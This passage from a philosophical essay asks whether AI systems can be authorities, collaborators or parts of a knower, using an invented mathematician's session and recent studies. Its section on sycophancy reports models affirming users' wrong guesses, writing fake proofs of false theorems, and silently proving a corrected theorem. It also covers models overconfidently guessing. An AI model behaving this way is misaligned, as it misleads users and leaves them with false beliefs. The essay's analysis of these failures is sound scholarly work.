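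If some AI systems are authorities, users have to decide whether to weigh an AI's verdict together with their own reasons or to set those reasons aside and adopt the verdict. Philosophers already ask the same question about human experts. A patient relying on a half-remembered magazine article would probably do better to set it aside. But a doctor who has examined the patient has evidence that the AI lacks, and should weigh that evidence together with the AI's verdict. Whether users actually defer when they should is a separate, psychological question.

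Bell objects that Hauswald's definition counts tree rings as authorities, because they indicate a tree's age very reliably. If any reliable indicator is an authority, the word "authority" adds nothing to "reliable". Hauswald could narrow the definition, for instance by requiring an authority to respond to questions across a whole subject, which would exclude tree rings.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. On their account, a person who has properly integrated an AI into their work can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be an expert and an authority. Their objection is more convincing for some of an expert's duties than for others. A very good record on similar cases seems to be enough to justify deferring to an AI on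 a single well-defined question, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. But people also expect an expert to notice when they have asked the wrong question, and a record of correct answers is weak evidence that an AI can do this.

### What would make trust warranted

Marchal and colleagues try to specify what would make an AI deserve trust. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes its epistemic environment. A chatbot answering one question hardly meets the autonomy requirement, while the system that worked for days on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture comes much closer.

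Such an agent should first be competent, which means more than scoring high on fixed tests. It should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its answers consistent as the world changes. For example, a system that learns of Leo XIV's election as pope should also update its answers about the Catholic Church's views.

Marchal and colleagues also ask for falsifiability, meaning that others must be able to show that a claim is wrong. The agent should provide a record of its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. They acknowledge two difficulties. The reasoning a model writes out may be plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer, and simply seeing an explanation can make users overconfident. A user who can follow the whole record also no longer has to take the AI's word, so the record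 mainly supports trust among users who cannot follow it, provided that someone else can and does.

Their remaining requirement is virtuous conduct: truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise. In their view, a system meets this requirement if it reliably behaves in these ways, whatever its internal states. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also avoids crediting models with beliefs, but it pairs competence with responsiveness to the audience's needs and vulnerabilities. The difference matters because the patient could misunderstand even a true and properly hedged answer.

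### Fluency and guessing

Humility is relatively easy to measure. Testers can ask a model factual questions and record how often it guesses instead of declining to answer when it does not know. Marchal and colleagues cite studies in which models often misjudged the limits of what they knew and tended to be overconfident.

The guessing rate makes a large difference to how reliable a model's answers are, though it is not an overall error rate, since a model that knows nearly everything rarely needs to guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40 and declines the rest, so 71% of its 84 answers are correct. The second guesses wrongly on only 2 and declines the rest, so 97% of its 62 answers are correct. These percentages are the values of *a* in Iizuka's formula, and a user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones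 cannot improve on them.

Such a user can learn little from how the answers are worded. Among people, fluency is some evidence of knowledge, because talking easily about kidney disease usually takes study, and people who do not know a subject well tend to hesitate. A language model can produce equally polished sentences whether its answer is right or wrong. Marchal and colleagues note that models are persuasive partly because their answers sound coherent and authoritative even when they are false. A measured guessing rate is therefore much better evidence than how an answer sounds, although a rate measured on one set of factual questions may not hold for medical advice.

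### A trusted source and a collaborator

A source could meet all these standards without being a collaborator. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) describes cooperative speakers as people who care about getting things right for their conversational partners, and regards this care as a form of respect. A good reference librarian cares in this way, and readers are right to trust the librarian's answers. But readers decide what to look for and how to use what they find, and they aren't expected to list the librarian as a co-author.

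A collaborator does not have to be a trusted source. Some mathematicians have brilliant but careless co-authors whose every line needs checking. In the invented working session, the mathematician took nothing on the AI's word. The AI looked like a collaborator because it led her to switch from induction to determinants and revised its proof when she objected. If she had only asked it whether a standard theorem holds for singular matrices and believed the answer, she would have been collaborating with it less, even though she would have been relying on it more.

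## The view that AI systems can be partners in joint inquiry

Whether the AI in the invented session was a partner or only looked like one depends on what it takes to do something together. Philosophers call this joint action, in which participants pursue an end together and adjust to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example from John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece in that park could make the same movements, but only the dancers would be doing something together.

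On the partner view, an inquiry can be a joint action in which an AI participates. Few of the view's defenders think that an AI is a partner in every way that a human colleague is. They mostly argue that the standard theories of joint action, which philosophers wrote with adult humans in mind, set too strict a standard for who can participate.

### Shared plans

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, counts a joint scientific project among his examples, along with string quartets and painting a house. He builds joint action out of the plans that individuals make for themselves. Such plans are usually partial. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to buy a ticket, can't also go to Paris, and can work out later how to get from the airport to her house. For two people who share an intention to travel to Boston, Bratman gives five conditions:

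1. Each intends that the two of them make the trip.
2. Each intends that the other's intention help to bring it about, which excludes throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that each respond to what the other does.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

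Willingness to help follows from these conditions. If one traveler intends that both get to Boston and knows that the other can't manage the luggage, it would be irrational not to help carry it.

*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies an earlier version of the theory to AI and illustrates it with two flatmates cleaning a living room. If one vacuums before work and the other mops in the evening, they share a plan but never respond to each other's actions. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation", and it falls short of full collaboration.

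Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together. Those who don't meet them might still act together through different psychological mechanisms. An AI that fails some of the conditions could therefore still be a partner, though defenders of that view would need another argument to show that it is one.

### Joint commitment

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, starts from what people who act together owe each other. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand an explanation and rebuke him. José also needs her agreement to drop out without fault.

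Gilbert explains this through joint commitment. Two people become jointly committed to a goal when each openly expresses readiness to be committed to it with the other. Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, and each can hold the other to it because each helped to make it. Many philosophers think it is too strict to say that neither can leave alone. Gilbert allows exceptions that the parties understand from the start, as when two acquaintances who meet on Fifth Avenue walk together for as long as it suits them both.

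Bratman agrees that such obligations are common but denies that acting together requires them. Four musicians who have read Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing can still play a quartet. The disagreement matters for AI because Gilbert holds that joint commitment is both necessary and sufficient for acting together, while Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient. If Gilbert is right, anything that can't enter into a joint commitment can't act together with anyone.

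### The working session, condition by condition

The mathematician set the goal of proving her theorem, and the AI's output served that goal. For Bratman, someone who intends to do something also works out the means, rules out conflicting options and keeps the intention unless something new comes up. The AI worked on the means when it proposed determinants, but one short session gives little evidence of the rest, so the AI meets the first condition in part. The condition applies to the mathematician too. If she would have been just as happy to find the lemma in a textbook, she intended to prove the theorem with whatever help she could get, not that she and the AI prove it together.

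Nothing in the session suggests that the AI met the second condition. To meet it, the AI would have had to aim for her to take part, for instance by leaving her a step that she wanted to work out herself. Acting on her request is not enough, since a search engine does that too.

The AI does best on responsiveness. It repaired the proof in the right place when she objected, and she gave up on induction when it suggested determinants. She had not mentioned induction, and the AI had not asked what she had tried. Their plans meshed in the end, but only because she changed hers, which may be typical. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) measures morality, politeness and alignment turn by turn in nearly 27,000 conversations between people and AI systems, and concludes that an AI can reproduce the signals of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work.

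They also helped each other. She found the gap in the proof, and the AI translated the result for the proof checker, which made it easier for her to vouch for the lemma. Judged by behavior alone, the AI meets the requirement of mutual support.

It fails the fourth condition. The AI stopped working when she did, but only because it produces output when she sends a message, much as a car slows down when the driver stops pressing the pedal. Her intention didn't depend on the AI either, because she would have carried on alone if the service had gone down.

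The condition of openness is partly met. She can reread everything that passed between them, but Bratman requires the intentions themselves to be open to view, and she does not know whether the AI has any. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) adds that people rely on common ground (shared assumptions and goals) and on quick repair of misunderstandings, both of which language models often support weakly. Her week of failed attempts at induction, for example, never became common ground.

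On Gilbert's theory, the AI is not a partner, because nobody can owe it anything and it is doubtful that it can owe anything to anyone. If the mathematician had closed her laptop after the first faulty proof, the AI would have had no standing to rebuke her. Gilbert's theory is less strict than Bratman's about motives. Marta and José can be walking to the bank together even if each secretly hopes not to get there, so having no interest of its own in the theorem would not exclude an AI.

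The AI and the human were less responsive to each other in the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture than in the session, although the AI contributed far more to the proof. The system worked without Turturean until it had a complete proof, so the two engaged in prepackaged cooperation at most. The copies of the model did respond to one another, so if there was a joint inquiry during those days, it was probably among them. A system may therefore be less of a partner when it can do more of the work alone, even though it contributes more.

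### Minimal joint action

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, respond by lowering the requirements. They first reject two arguments that would exclude machines altogether.

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an agent can't have a single belief or desire in isolation. For example, someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid and understand what pouring is, or the intention has no content. On his view, an agent therefore has a whole web of connected beliefs or none. Strasser and Wilby object that young children and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a web. Every child would also have to acquire the whole web at once, whereas development looks gradual.

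The other argument, from Searle, is that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion, so a machine can behave but not act. Strasser and Wilby answer that the way living things achieve agency may not be the only way.

Strasser and Wilby conclude that we should assume by default that some artificial systems can take part in joint action. This conclusion is premature, because although young children show that a partner does not need a full web of beliefs, children have other things that an AI may lack. The argument against Davidson also matters less for language models than for the robots they often have in mind. A language model can answer many connected questions about coffee, liquids and pouring, so the doubt is whether it has beliefs at all.

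Proponents of this view propose a minimal, asymmetric form of joint action, in which the human and the machine must meet different conditions. Strasser's *From tools to social agents* (2020) argues that social abilities can take more than one form, so the machine needs only minimal agency and an ability to coordinate. The human can bring the richer intentions that Bratman describes.

### The AI-stance

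Strasser and Wilby also ask how a person should make sense of such a partner. They start from Daniel Dennett's account of three "stances" from which people explain and predict things. From the physical stance, we predict a falling stone by the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict that an alarm clock will ring because someone built it to. From the intentional stance, we predict a chess player's move by asking what someone who wants to win would do.

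In their view, the intentional stance credits an AI with too much. The design stance credits it with too little, because an AI can act rationally within its domain in ways that are hard to predict from its purpose. They propose an "AI-stance" in between. Someone who takes this stance treats the AI as fully rational about means, and perhaps expert enough to defer to completely, but as having nothing to contribute about ends.

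This describes the working session well. The AI found a route to the theorem but never raised the question of whether the theorem was worth proving. But this makes it hard to call the AI a partner, because Bratman requires collaborators to intend the end. For example, two people making hollandaise sauce are not collaborating if one is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they call the joint action minimal.

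They expected the limit to last because they thought evaluating ends would require artificial general intelligence, which they considered unlikely to arrive soon. That expectation looks less safe now. The copies of the model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture set their own intermediate goals. These goals were still means to an end Turturean had chosen, so the AI-stance fits the case. But setting them meant deciding what would be worth proving next, which is also much of what mathematicians do when they choose ends.

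### Junior participants and their critics

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) explore whether some exchanges with language models fall between mere tool use and properly social interaction. They discuss whether future models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, somewhat like a small child helping a parent bake a cake.

In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, a 2025 conference paper, Franda and Sansò object to comparing AI systems with young children and animals. Young children and animals lack an adult's cognitive abilities, but they have emotions, which help them connect with others. AI systems have no emotions, so Franda and Sansò suggest calling them non-social agents, which can act with purpose but can't enter into genuine social relations.

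The objection is stronger for friendship than for inquiry. Two mathematicians who dislike each other and communicate only by terse letters can still write a paper together. Emotions might matter indirectly, if curiosity or embarrassment about mistakes keeps people honest in their work, but then the main question is whether an AI has another source of that honesty. The proposed category is still useful because it allows for an AI that contributes to an inquiry on purpose without being a partner.

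Zhang and Varshney raise a more demanding objection in *Conceptualizing Agency*, a 2025 workshop paper. They describe a playwright and an actor creating a play. The actor may not grasp the whole script, but she can defer to the playwright, who knows what they are doing and why, and each is aware of the other as someone who understands the project. They argue that if an AI voice replaces the actor, nobody is there to recognize the playwright or to give and receive reasons. In their view, a better simulation would not help because the AI would still lack consciousness.

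They are right that a convincing performance doesn't prove mutual recognition. But their claim that work with AI stays static doesn't fit the session, in which the mathematician's objection led to a better proof. That exchange of reasons served its mathematical purpose whether or not the AI was conscious. So mutual recognition may be necessary for a full human partnership but not for an inquiry in which each side corrects the other.

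One taxonomy of human-machine interaction has separate names for these possibilities:

- **Coordination:** the person and the machine have different goals but take each other's activity into account.
- **Collaboration:** they share a goal that the person has set, and people have foreseen and programmed everything the machine might do.
- **Cooperation:** they share a goal that the person has set, but nobody has foreseen everything the machine might do.
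- **Social partnership:** the participants are broadly on a par, and each can treat the other as an end and not merely as a means.

The AI in the session belongs under cooperation because nobody had foreseen the determinants. The proof checker would seem to belong under collaboration, which is odd because few people would ordinarily call it a collaborator. The taxonomy does show that a machine can surprise its user without being the user's equal.

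### Aiming at the right answer

All these proposals assume that the AI works toward its user's goal, which in an inquiry is to find the right answer. But language models are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. An AI might therefore be seeking approval when it appears to be working on the problem.

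In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how this affects an inquiry. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new example. One group used the chatbot with its ordinary behavior. For other groups, the researchers told the chatbot to confirm the participant's guess, contradict it, or flatter the participant. A last group saw examples from a fixed list of random even numbers.

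Only 5.9% of the people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. The rate was about as low with the chatbot instructed to confirm (8.4%). People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, by an average of 5.4 points, even though they found the rule least often, while confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points among those who saw random examples.

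The chatbot could produce this result without saying anything false. Suppose the numbers go up to 100 and someone guesses "even numbers that increase by 2". Only 48 triples fit that guess, while 125,000 fit the true rule. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12 and the person takes it for a random draw, they should raise the odds of their guess against the true rule by a factor of about 2,600. A random example such as 40-12-88 would refute the guess.

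Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let *d*₀ be what a person has seen so far, and let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the probability the person gives to each hypothesis *h*. The person picks a guess according to these probabilities, and the chatbot then produces an example *d*₁ that is typical of the guess. Averaged over all guesses and examples,

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Across many users, the conversation does not bring them closer to the truth, although each user tends to grow more confident in their own guess. This happens even to perfectly rational users if they assume that the examples come from the world and not from their guess.

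The task was abstract and took most people about five minutes, so the effect may differ when people care about the answer. The comparison with random examples was also exploratory, though the gap is large. Constant disagreement does not aim at the truth any more than constant agreement does. The chatbot told to contradict people helped only 14.1% of them find the rule, about half as many as random examples did. If someone guessed "increases by 2", it might offer 2-8-14, which suggests another rule that is too narrow.

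A second study comes closer to the mathematician's situation. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 504 plausible but false theorems, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is false. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, offered a "proof" of the false theorems 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time.

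A tendency to please the user explains only part of this. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not, so inability also explains part of the result. In another test, the researchers made the false theorem look like something the model had proposed, and the rates rose by as much as 15.6%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) likewise finds, in 1,200 rule-discovery games, that models failed more often when they mostly ran tests that fit their current hypothesis. Human researchers have this bias too and still count as collaborators.

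Telling the models to check the statement first helped, improving DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1%. But most of the gain came from answers that proved the correct theorem without mentioning that the user's version was false. A partner who did this would be aiming at the truth but leaving the other person with a false belief, which is contrary to Bratman's condition of openness.

These models date from 2025, and Petrov and colleagues found that the more capable ones were generally less sycophantic. But progress alone may not remove the problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested newer models on probability exercises that came with wrong suggestions. Performance fell by 34% on average when another model had written a misleading justification for the suggestion, and by 11% and 7% with two simpler kinds of suggestion. Some of the strongest models were among the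 most vulnerable.

Sycophancy does not rule out partnership altogether. Bratman allows partners to have different reasons for taking part, and a human co-author may join a project mainly to impress a senior colleague. This motive does no harm as long as being right is what impresses the colleague. It becomes a problem when the colleague is wrong, and the models in these studies often agreed with users who were wrong.

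That weakens the best evidence for partnership in the working session. The AI revised its proof when the mathematician objected, but her objection was correct, so an AI aiming for a valid proof and an AI aiming to satisfy her would both have made the repair. She could tell them apart by objecting to a step she knows is sound and seeing whether the AI defends it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns of a similar risk in social research, where an AI agent's analysis may follow the researcher's stated expectations instead of the data. A false objection is harder to construct there because nobody knows the right answer.

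The mathematician is better protected. If she accepts only proofs that pass the proof checker, the AI can satisfy her only with a valid proof. But then her use of the checker, rather than the AI's own aims, keeps the inquiry directed at the truth.

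## The view that the knower is the person and the AI together

The mathematician reached her lemma with a model that suggested it, a checker that tested it and her own reading of the proof. The instrument, source and partner views treat these as separate and describe what the AI is to the person. On a fourth view, the knower is the mathematician, the model and the checker together.

Philosophers have developed this view through the ideas of extended knowledge and group knowledge. Extended knowledge belongs to a person but rests partly on processes outside the person's head. Group knowledge belongs to a group as a whole, even if no member holds all the grounds for it, which is one way to understand what Hardwig's 99 physicists knew. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* makes a similar distinction between the underlying theories. Theories of the extended mind concern when an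 outside resource belongs to one individual's cognitive system, while theories of distributed cognition concern how people and artifacts divide up a task.

If the AI is part of a person's mind, it is not normally her collaborator, any more than her memory is, but if she and the AI are members of a group, it might be.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

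They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too. Inga believed the address before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook. They pick out four features that make this plausible:

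1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They call the fourth arguable, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

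These are conditions for belief, not for knowledge. If Otto had written "51st Street" by mistake, his notebook would have held a false belief. Many philosophers use virtue reliabilism to explain what turns belief into knowledge. It holds that a person knows something when one of their own reliable abilities produces the true belief. *What "extended me" knows* (2015) discusses the resulting idea of "extended knowers", whose abilities may depend on systems that reach beyond the brain and body.

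### From a notebook to a language model

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of the conditions, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. Many people now fit that description. Someone who asks a chatbot about nearly everything, on a phone always within reach, meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto does.

The mathematician doesn't meet the other two. She had never endorsed the lemma before the model proposed it, and she read the proof twice and found a mistake. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for cases roughly like this, between creation a person steers from within and processes that extend beyond the person. The word suits the determinants because she neither thought of them nor had them stored anywhere.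 If she saves the lemma in a file and looks it up for years without rechecking it, the file could come to hold one of her beliefs the way Otto's notebook holds his.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored them in a database outside the model. When someone asks a question, a separate program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. When asked "Who is Otto?", the ordinary model discussed the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy identified him as the man with the notebook.

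They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, and discuss two problems. The first is redundancy. When they switched off the database and told the model to impersonate Clark, it still answered some questions nearly as well, so it must already have had much of the information in its parameters. Otto presumably has no other memory of the museum's address. The second problem is agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate program, not the model, triggers the database search.

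A human user can run into the same problems. A search engine that puts an AI summary above every page of results queries the AI on the user's behalf, which puts the user in something like Digital Andy's position. The mathematician doesn't have these problems, because she had no memory of the lemma to fall back on and she chose when to write to the model.

### Endorsing and checking

Of the classical conditions, automatic endorsement causes the most trouble for this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that users should not automatically endorse what language models produce, so a model that is used well fails the conditions and is "consulted, not extended".

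So, on this theory, the more carefully someone uses an AI, the less it counts as part of that person's mind. The mathematician checked the AI's proof and objected to it, much as she would with a colleague, so the theory leaves the AI outside her mind. The patient who believes every sentence the AI writes about a rare disease comes closer to having an extended mind but is hardly conducting an inquiry. Within the working session, the proof checker is a better candidate than the language model for being part of the mathematician's mind, because she accepts its verdict without question, even though it is much less collaborative than the language model.

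Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs might be located in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Their example is a waiter who remembers someone's favorite meals. But a colleague can be both part of a person's mind and that person's collaborator only on different matters. A mathematician may rely on her co-author's memory for the statement of an old theorem and argue with him about a new one. On this theory, he would be part of her mind about the old theorem and her collaborator on the new one.

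*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers to call language models "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic endorsement. Unlike notebooks, extenders adapt and have abilities of their own, so they bring risks that notebooks mostly don't. The user's own ability may waste away, and someone may manipulate the user through the extender. This describes the risks sensibly, but without automatic endorsement, the theory needs another way to distinguish a part of a mind from a reference book.

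### Continuous two-way interaction

Palermos proposes in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* that an artifact becomes part of a person's cognitive system if and only if the two interact continuously and each affects the other. A shopping list fails this requirement because it does not change in response to the shopper, and a directory service may fail for the same reason. The requirement is meant to prevent what critics call cognitive bloat, in which everything a person ever looks up counts as part of their mind.

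The requirement also removes the conflict between endorsing and checking. The mathematician's objection changed the AI's proof, and the new proof changed what she believed, so her checking was half of the interaction. It is less clear that the interaction was continuous, because she and the AI exchanged only a few messages, with long pauses while she read. If that counts as continuous, two mathematicians who write to each other every week might also share a cognitive system.

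The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a clearer case. The model reached the first complete proof without interacting with Turturean, so the model was not part of Turturean's mind at the time.

Palermos (2014) argues in *Knowledge and cognitive integration* that the abilities that make someone a knower may extend to artifacts and even to other agents, and that only this extension can explain what research teams know. This position is consistent, but it means that the criterion no longer distinguishes a part of one's mind from a colleague. A user who wants to know whether an AI is a collaborator would need a different criterion.

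It is also hard to say what observation would show that a model belongs inside the boundary of the knower. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (Biempica, 2026) notes that theories of this kind have had difficulty separating real components of thinking from background conditions that merely affect it. The working session would have stopped without electricity, but nobody thinks the power station was part of the mathematician's mind. Requiring two-way interaction rules out the power station, but that shows only that the criterion agrees with our intuitions in an easy case.

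### Responding to contrary evidence

Palermos also proposes a low standard for justification. A person whose cognitive abilities work together properly can be justified in a belief merely by having no doubts about how they arrived at it. This is plausible for eyesight and memory, because something often feels wrong when they fail, but less plausible for a language model. The mathematician, for example, may have had no doubts about the faulty proof after her first reading.

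Cañas (2025), in *Agency, relativism and extended knowledge*, raises a related objection to theories that combine the extended mind with virtue reliabilism. A responsible believer must be disposed to respond appropriately to defeating reasons (reasons to think a belief is false or badly supported) and must actually do so. Cañas argues that these theories cannot explain this because their basic principles lead to skepticism. In Cañas's view, they can succeed only if their defenders add epistemic relativism, roughly the view that whether a belief is justified depends on a set of standards and that no set is correct for everyone.

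A simple version of relativism has a serious drawback when applied to AI. A user whose standards treat a fluent explanation as good evidence would be responding properly to reasons by those standards, so the people who most need correction would be the hardest to criticize.

The working session suggests a simpler version of the worry. If the knower is the mathematician and the AI together, one part of the knower did all the noticing. A defender can reply that the parts of a brain that store an address are probably not the parts that question it, yet we still say that the person had second thoughts. This reply works as long as the person keeps checking. It does not help in the patient's case, because no part of the combined knower is looking for mistakes.

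### Who else has a hand in an extended mind

If a commercial model were part of someone's mind, a company would control part of that mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, replacing a model overnight would be more like tampering with its users' memories than like updating software.

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) defends the idea that language models are constituents of extended human agency but reports several such criticisms. Haraldsen argues that older aids such as writing served their users' purposes, whereas the makers of many digital systems design them for corporate interests that may conflict with the user's. Aagaard argues that philosophers too readily assume that people and their devices are in harmony, and overlook distraction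 and the loss of skills. These criticisms don't show that AI cannot be part of a mind, but they give users a reason not to let it become part of theirs too easily, which again means checking its output.

### Groups that have beliefs of their own

The other direction leaves the person's mind as it is and makes the person and the AI members of a group. Here the usual starting point is group agency, because a group that can know something presumably has to be able to believe it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

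- It has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Economists explain what a firm does by what it wants and expects, and no other explanation works nearly as well. This is a provisional reason to think that the firm really is an agent, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to think that the fields exist. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike act together, but List holds that joint action alone does not make a group an agent, and that the agents are still the individual workers.

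A group's beliefs can also differ from those of its members, and in extreme cases no member shares the group's view. Suppose a journal asks three referees to vote on each of the three steps in a proof, and each referee rejects a different step. Every step passes by two votes to one, so the journal accepts the proof, though all three referees think it is faulty. List cites formal results showing that a group may have to accept such differences to be rational as a whole.

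List argues that sophisticated AI systems can meet the same three conditions, although some weaker systems may be better described as advanced tools. A firm can be understood as an artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Since the conditions concern how a system is organized and not what it is made of, they don't seem to exclude a group with both human and artificial members.

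On List's test, the mathematician and her AI are at most like the strikers. Their conversation contains something like a shared belief (the lemma holds, with the zero case treated separately) and something like a shared goal. But she has the final say on everything, so whatever the pair "believes" is what she believes. Her beliefs and goals, together with the AI's outputs, explain the whole session, and treating the pair as a third agent explains nothing more.

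A different arrangement might pass. Suppose a hospital operates whenever an AI judges that a scan shows a tumor and a surgeon judges that the patient would survive the operation. The hospital could then operate even though the surgeon thinks the scan is clear and the AI has no view about surgery, so the decision belongs to neither of them. But the hospital's rule is what makes this a decision, and other people have to maintain that rule, so the agent is the hospital and not the surgeon-AI pair.

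Similarly, the most plausible group agent behind the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is the company, PSI, which started the run and announced the result in its own name. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds requirements that support this choice. Members must go along with the group intentionally, if not always voluntarily, and the group must have a spokesperson or an agreed procedure for speaking on its behalf. It must also be able to make commitments and honor them. A company can meet these requirements, but nobody has authorized the mathematician to speak for herself and her chatbot when she says "we".

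The copies of the model are a more unusual candidate. The run is probably easier to explain by what the copies together were trying to prove than by following each copy separately. If so, they may have formed a group agent with no human member, at least until the run ended. It is much more doubtful that such a group can make commitments.

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that a language model cannot be a contributing member of a group that understands something, even on accounts that allow a group to understand what its members do not. Members of such a group must recognize that they depend on one another, and DuVall holds that language models can't. The physicists in Hardwig's example plainly could. The copies of the model built on and checked one another's results, so they at least behaved as if they could. The argument therefore depends on whether recognition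 requires more than the right behavior. It also concerns understanding rather than knowledge. A group might know something partly through a member that recognizes nothing, as a weather service knows tomorrow's forecast partly through its computers.

### Epistemic partnership and co-agency

Several recent frameworks use the language of shared agency more freely. The most ambitious, *Cognitio Emergens* (Lin, 2025), describes three ways of working with AI in science. In "directed" agency, researchers use AI as a tool. In "contributory" agency, the AI also raises questions and suggests changes of direction unprompted, but humans still make the final decisions. In "partnership" agency, the contributions become difficult to separate, and knowledge belongs to the human-AI system rather than to either party. Teams move among these, for instance returning to directed agency when the stakes are high.

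Mixed contributions do not by themselves establish a shared knower. Two cooks may be unable to say which of them got the soup right, but that does not mean the kitchen knows how to make soup. Good records can also separate the contributions. Turturean's timeline shows fairly clearly what the model did and what people did, so the proof would not count as a partnership on this test.

Lin's most useful idea is "epistemic alienation", in which researchers lose interpretive control over claims that they formally endorse. One could test for this by asking researchers to explain the results of their AI-assisted papers without help. Lin's further claim, that partnerships produce insights neither side could have reached alone, can also be tested, but confirming it would not settle who knows the result, since the same is true of a person with a microscope.

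*Generative AI User Experience* proposes that students and teachers negotiate three "contracts" with an AI, which roughly cover whether to believe it, who does the thinking and who is responsible for the work. Users revise these terms as they go, which would explain why a person can both trust and distrust the same system. But this explains only the user's experience. The AI does not accept or refuse any terms, so the negotiation takes place mostly between the user and the school.

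In *Learning with machines* (2026), "epistemic co-agency" is a stance in which the learner challenges the AI's assumptions, brings out contradictions and asserts "epistemic sovereignty" over the result. This is good advice, and it is close to what the mathematician did. But a learner with sovereignty over the result does not share authority with the AI, so the term "co-agency" implies more than the theory supports. Beyond description, these frameworks mainly offer guidance on how to work with AI and a few testable claims. They do not provide a condition that a person and an AI must meet to know something jointly.

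The table sets this view beside the other three.

| View | The working session | The Aaronson–Ambainis proof | What a collaborator must have | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as instrument | The mathematician found the lemma, using a model and a proof checker. | Turturean and PSI found the proof, using a research system. | The capacity to choose ends and bear responsibility | AI systems that choose their own questions and pursue them without being told to |
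| AI as source | She took nothing on the AI's word, so it was not a source for her. | Aaronson relies on human experts and a Lean certificate, not on the model's word. | More than credibility: it must also help to shape the inquiry | Evidence that users gain nothing from weighing what an answer says, beyond knowing the system's record |
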